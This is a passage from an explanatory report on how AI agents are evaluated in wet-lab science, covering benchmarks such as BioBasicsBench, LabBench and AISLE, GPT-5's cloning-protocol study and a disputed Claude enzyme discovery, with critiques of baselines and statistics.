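This approach can test the judgement that BixBench3 leaves out. If designers set the size of a treatment's effect and then mislabel some samples, an agent should get close to the right figure only if it notices the mislabelling. The agent also can't remember the answer from a paper. Designers can tell hard problems from unanswerable ones by making the hidden effect stronger until a standard analysis finds it.

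Simulated data contains random variation, so even a perfect analysis rarely gives the exact true value. Suppose the true effect is 0.30 and the best possible estimate has a standard error of 0.05. If the grader accepted only answers between 0.25 and 0.35, a perfect analyst would fail about a third of the time. The accepted range has to be wide enough to avoid this but narrow enough to reject a careless analysis.

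The greater weakness is that a simulation contains only the complications its designers thought of, while real data has many others. Anthropic raises this doubt about SciGym, a benchmark set in a simulated laboratory. CompBioBench, from the drug companies Genentech and Roche, tries to get the advantages of both kinds of data by combining simulated data with real datasets whose labels its makers have scrambled or removed. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81% on it. Altering real data keeps the natural noise, and the makers know the correct answer for certain, but only for questions about what they changed.

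## Judging AI by laboratory results

The novice trial measured what beginners could do in the laboratory with AI's help. Other studies use experiments to test a model's own proposals, such as a change to a laboratory method.

In the best-known study of this kind, OpenAI's GPT-5 improved a common DNA-copying method 79-fold. Most of the gain came from a simple change in how scientists handled the bacterial cells, and GPT-5 was not compared with a human expert or a search program given the same number of tries. Such studies are rare. In most tests of AI for laboratory work, models still interpret existing results.

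### BioBasicsBench

BioBasicsBench, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has 100 routine tasks from real experiments. DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) reports that OpenAI built it with Ligo, a biotechnology company that designs enzymes. An agent receives images of gels or bacterial colonies on plates, microscope images, or instrument readings. It has to read them, notice mistakes, and decide whether the evidence supports a conclusion. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that everyday lab work includes failed experiments and ambiguous images, which benchmarks built from figures in scientific papers may miss.

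GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 66.7% of the available points and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%, both at a setting that allows extra reasoning. With 100 tasks, each score could be off by nearly 10 points, but a 23-point gap is too large to be due to chance. Astra lost about 41% fewer points than the older model. Like LifeSciBench's average score, the 66.7% is not the share of tasks passed.

One of Astra's mistakes was on a colony PCR, a quick check of which bacteria have taken up a piece of DNA. In a simplified, made-up example, a scientist has tried to insert a gene for a green fluorescent protein into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy. Some bacteria will have taken up the plasmid without the gene. PCR copies the stretch of DNA around the insertion point. This stretch is 200 base pairs long without the gene and 920 with it. A gel then separates the copies by length.

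| Lane | Band |
|---|---|
| No DNA | none |
| Known empty plasmid | 200 |
| Colony A | 200 |
| Colony B | 200 |
| Colony C | 920 |
| Colony D | 200 |

1. The lane without DNA is blank, so stray DNA has probably not contaminated the test.
2. The empty plasmid gives a band at 200, and colonies A, B and D match it. They don't carry the gene.
3. Colony C has the longer band, so it is the one to grow.
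4. The band shows only that the insert has the right length. The scientist still has to sequence it to rule out errors.

DeepTech深科技 reports that Astra told the two band patterns apart but misidentified what each one represented, so it chose the wrong colony. In the example, that would mean growing colony A, B or D. An agent can therefore describe a gel correctly and still give useless advice.

On another task, Astra missed some colonies on a plate and counted some blank spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% above the reference count. The net error can understate the number of mistakes because missed colonies offset false ones. If a plate has 100 colonies and an agent misses 8 but counts 20 blank spots, its total of 112 is only 12% too high, although it made 28 errors.

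OpenAI cautions that the higher score doesn't make Astra's judgement reliable, and lists reading images, checking controls and using the experimental context as weak points. Since the tasks are routine, a laboratory would probably want a score much closer to 100% before letting an agent choose colonies unchecked.

### Choosing and predicting experiments

Scientists also have to decide which experiment to run next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests AI agents on this with 20 tasks from real drug discovery and genomics records. It is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench. Each task gives the agent the information the laboratory had at the time and requires it to commit to a next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, though Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus took 35 minutes.

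The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in noticing which evidence matters. The scores probably understate the agents' judgement somewhat, because the criteria follow what the laboratory decided, and a different experiment might have been just as sensible. The organisers also reworked tasks that a model passed trivially.

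Another approach is to have models predict results that scientists already have but haven't published. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes OpenAI's Bio-Probe, which uses 21 private results from seven academics. The model reads a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the experiment supports it. This needs no new laboratory work, and the model is unlikely to have seen the results in training, but 21 results is a very small sample. If a model predicted 15 of them correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy would run from about 50% to 86%, which barely excludes chance.

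LabWorkBench, a larger benchmark of the same kind, measures how well models link changes in real laboratory protocols to their outcomes. OpenAI reports scores of 63.2% for GPT-Rosalind and 55.8% for GPT-5.5. LabWorkBench's data are proprietary, so outsiders can't check the answers. Both tests cover only experiments that a scientist had already thought worth doing.

### GPT-5 and the cloning protocol

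Molecular cloning means joining pieces of DNA and putting them into bacteria, which then copy them. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a test of whether GPT-5 could improve a standard cloning method. OpenAI ran the study with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, and chose a harmless system consisting of a gene for green fluorescent protein and a widely used plasmid.

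The team kept the two pieces of DNA, the starting protocol and the prompts fixed. GPT-5 proposed changes, and scientists carried them out and returned the data. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) describes the same division of work. Apart from clarifying questions, the scientists gave the model no guidance, so the ideas were its own, though they postponed proposals that needed materials the laboratory didn't have on hand.

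For the joining step, GPT-5 made 8 to 10 proposals in each of five rounds and saw the best results before each new round. For the step that gets DNA into the cells, it made 13 proposals at once. The measure of success was the number of correct clones, confirmed by sequencing, from a fixed amount of DNA.

| Step | Proposals tested | Best proposal, in general terms | Gain over the standard protocol |
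|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the DNA | 44 | add two proteins that help matching ends find each other | 2.6-fold |
| Getting it into cells | 13 | concentrate the cells first | 36-fold |
| Both together | – | – | 79-fold |

OpenAI's announcement misleadingly credits the 79-fold improvement to a "novel mechanism". The new mechanism is the pair of proteins, which accounts for a factor of only 2.6. Most of the improvement came from concentrating the cells. Scientists consider these cells fragile and usually avoid handling them so roughly, so the suggestion was useful. However, a similar approach that concentrates cells at an earlier stage was already in the literature.

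The pair of proteins is the more original idea. Biochemists had studied how the two interact, but to OpenAI's knowledge, nobody had used them together in this way in a laboratory method. The team tested the explanation by leaving proteins out. With only one of the two, the reaction did worse than the standard protocol. With neither, but with the other changes kept, it did worse than with both, so the new heating steps alone can't explain the gain.

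### How far to trust the 79-fold gain

The scientists measured each of the 57 proposals only once in the first screen, and picking the best of many single measurements exaggerates how good the winner is. If none of the 44 joining reactions were really better than the standard one, and a single measurement were typically off by 30%, the best of the 44 would still look about 66% better by luck.

OpenAI's team found this kind of exaggeration when it retested the top eight joining reactions, many of which showed smaller effects the second time. One from the fifth round held up and became the final version. The reported gains come from three separate validation experiments, so luck in the screen doesn't explain them.

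A robot also repeated part of the work, using the best reaction from the first round rather than the final one. This reaction improved on the standard protocol by a factor of 2.13 when the robot ran it and 2.39 when people did. The agreement is encouraging, though the robot produced only about a tenth as many colonies as people did with either protocol.

All of these repeats test the protocol, not whether GPT-5 would find it again, because the model went through the five rounds only once. A second attempt with the same prompts might have produced a better protocol or nothing useful.

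The study also used only one pair of DNA pieces and one measure of success. OpenAI says the improvements are specific to this set-up. A count of clones doesn't measure a method's cost or difficulty. OpenAI doesn't expect the two-protein version to compete with the simpler standard method for most purposes.

The biggest gap is that the experiment did not compare GPT-5's ideas with anyone else's. The standard protocol is a fair starting point, but it is sold and used partly because it is simple, with everything in one tube at one temperature. GPT-5 could drop that constraint, and a biologist with the same freedom and the same 57 tries might also have found large gains. Adding a heat-stable DNA-binding protein had already improved the joining step by about 2.5-fold, almost exactly as much as GPT-5's pair did.

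OpenAI then did a much larger search with Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs automated laboratories. DeepTech深科技 reports that, over six rounds, GPT-5 and the equipment tested more than 36,000 recipes for making protein outside living cells and cut the protein's cost by about 40% compared with the best earlier recipe. The best earlier recipe is a stronger baseline than an off-the-shelf protocol, but the comparison still doesn't separate the model's contribution from the equipment's, since a simple search program might have done as well with 36,000 tests.

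### AISLE: seven models in two laboratories

AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), released in November 2026, comes closer to a controlled comparison. The University of New South Wales, the National University of Singapore, EPFL in Lausanne and the University of California, Berkeley lead it, and researchers from companies such as NVIDIA and Eli Lilly took part. AISLE tests solution chemistry, not biology. A typical task is to mix four to eight ingredients to match a target colour, usually with 12 rounds of experiments.

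Seven models, connected to automated laboratories in Sydney and Singapore, ran 4,079 real experiments through the same software and rarely succeeded. DeepTech深科技 reports that in Sydney, 3 of 54 runs with four ingredients met the strict standard, and none of the 54 runs with eight ingredients did.

GPT-5.5 scored much higher for optimisation in simulated experiments (90.74) than in real ones (16.46). The gap suggests that simulated scores are weak evidence of performance in a real laboratory. Developers will still be tempted to rely on simulations because they are much cheaper to run.

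In some runs, the organisers also introduced a hidden fault that made the equipment start dispensing the wrong amounts. The models got back on target in 12 of 20 such runs. Claude retested an old recipe, got a different result and correctly concluded that something had changed, but kept mixing old and new data until the last round. Kimi noticed a similar inconsistency but attributed it to noise.

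Gemini was the best model at optimising real experiments, but it recovered in none of its three faulty runs. Three runs are too few to show that Gemini is unusually weak at this, because a model with the average recovery rate of 60% would fail all three about 6% of the time. Still, noticing that an instrument has drifted is ordinary laboratory work, and a test that scores models only on their best recipe would not measure that skill.

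### Why laboratory tests are rare

Experiments are slow. A cycle of the cloning study took one or two days, which OpenAI considers relatively fast, while an AISLE experiment took about 11 minutes of machine time. Zitnik (2026) contrasts this with mathematics, where a program can often check a candidate solution using almost no resources. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, he describes AI's cycle of hypothesis and experiment in biomedicine as still "often anecdotal". Researchers use AI a lot, but it helps less in the laboratory, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall covers in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

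Organisers save time by choosing experiments with a quick, clear signal. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* explains that the Ginkgo work used a green fluorescent protein because its glow is fast to measure and hard to misread. AISLE's colours have the same advantage. But these tests favour problems with one number to maximise, unlike much of biology.

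Biological results also vary from day to day, so experiments need controls. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes a Google system that designs molecules and tests them with a robot. In a screen involving myoglobin, a muscle protein, the system identified what looked like a better molecule, but controls showed that it didn't recognise its target. Without the controls, the system would have reported a success. Instead, it changed its design rules and did better in the next round.

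Judging the AI itself requires another kind of control, in which a person or a simple search program does the same task. The program is often Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical curve to the results so far and picks the next test where a good result seems likely or the uncertainty is large.

In *SlowLab* (Feng, 2026), agents ran a simulated greenhouse for a year and then recommended a climate setting. Three low-cost language models ended up near the setting that growers normally use, which might seem competent, but Bayesian optimisation started from that same setting and did clearly better. The agents had planted everything in two batches, so nothing they measured during a season affected what they planted.

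The cloning study would need a biologist as a control as well as a search program, because the program can tune temperatures and amounts but can't suggest a protein that isn't on its list. If GPT-5, the biologist and the program each had 44 reactions, the number used in the original study, and each repeated the whole search five times, the laboratory would have to run 660 reactions before any validation.

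### A CRISPR-like enzyme system

Companies also present discoveries made outside any test as evidence of what their models can do. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists have adapted to edit genes. One of CRISPR's distinguishing features is a series of repeated DNA sequences.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that an AI agent spotted the DNA repeats by eye, which led Anthropic to the enzymes. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) describes the find as an unusual DNA pattern in the genetic code of viruses. As of late September, nobody knew what the system does. Its resemblance to CRISPR is a good reason to study it, but doesn't show that it defends against anything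 or could edit genes.

Hunt reports that the claim had become controversial by early October. A successful search alone doesn't show how much people guided it, or whether other researchers had already found the same thing but not published it.

Overlap with earlier work is just as hard to rule out for open problems in mathematics as it is in biology. If other researchers independently found the same biological pattern as Claude, that would be mild evidence that the pattern is real, but not that Claude found it unaided.

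A test designed in advance would settle much of this. The organisers would register the data and the goal before the run and publish every instruction people gave the agents, which would show how much people steered them. Research groups could deposit encrypted summaries of their unpublished findings, as First Proof's organisers did with their answers, to establish who knew what and when. Running ordinary repeat-finding software on the same data would show whether the search needed an AI agent.

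Predictions about the enzymes' function could still be properly tested. Claude and several human specialists could each write down what they think the system does, and a laboratory could then run the experiments without knowing who made each prediction.
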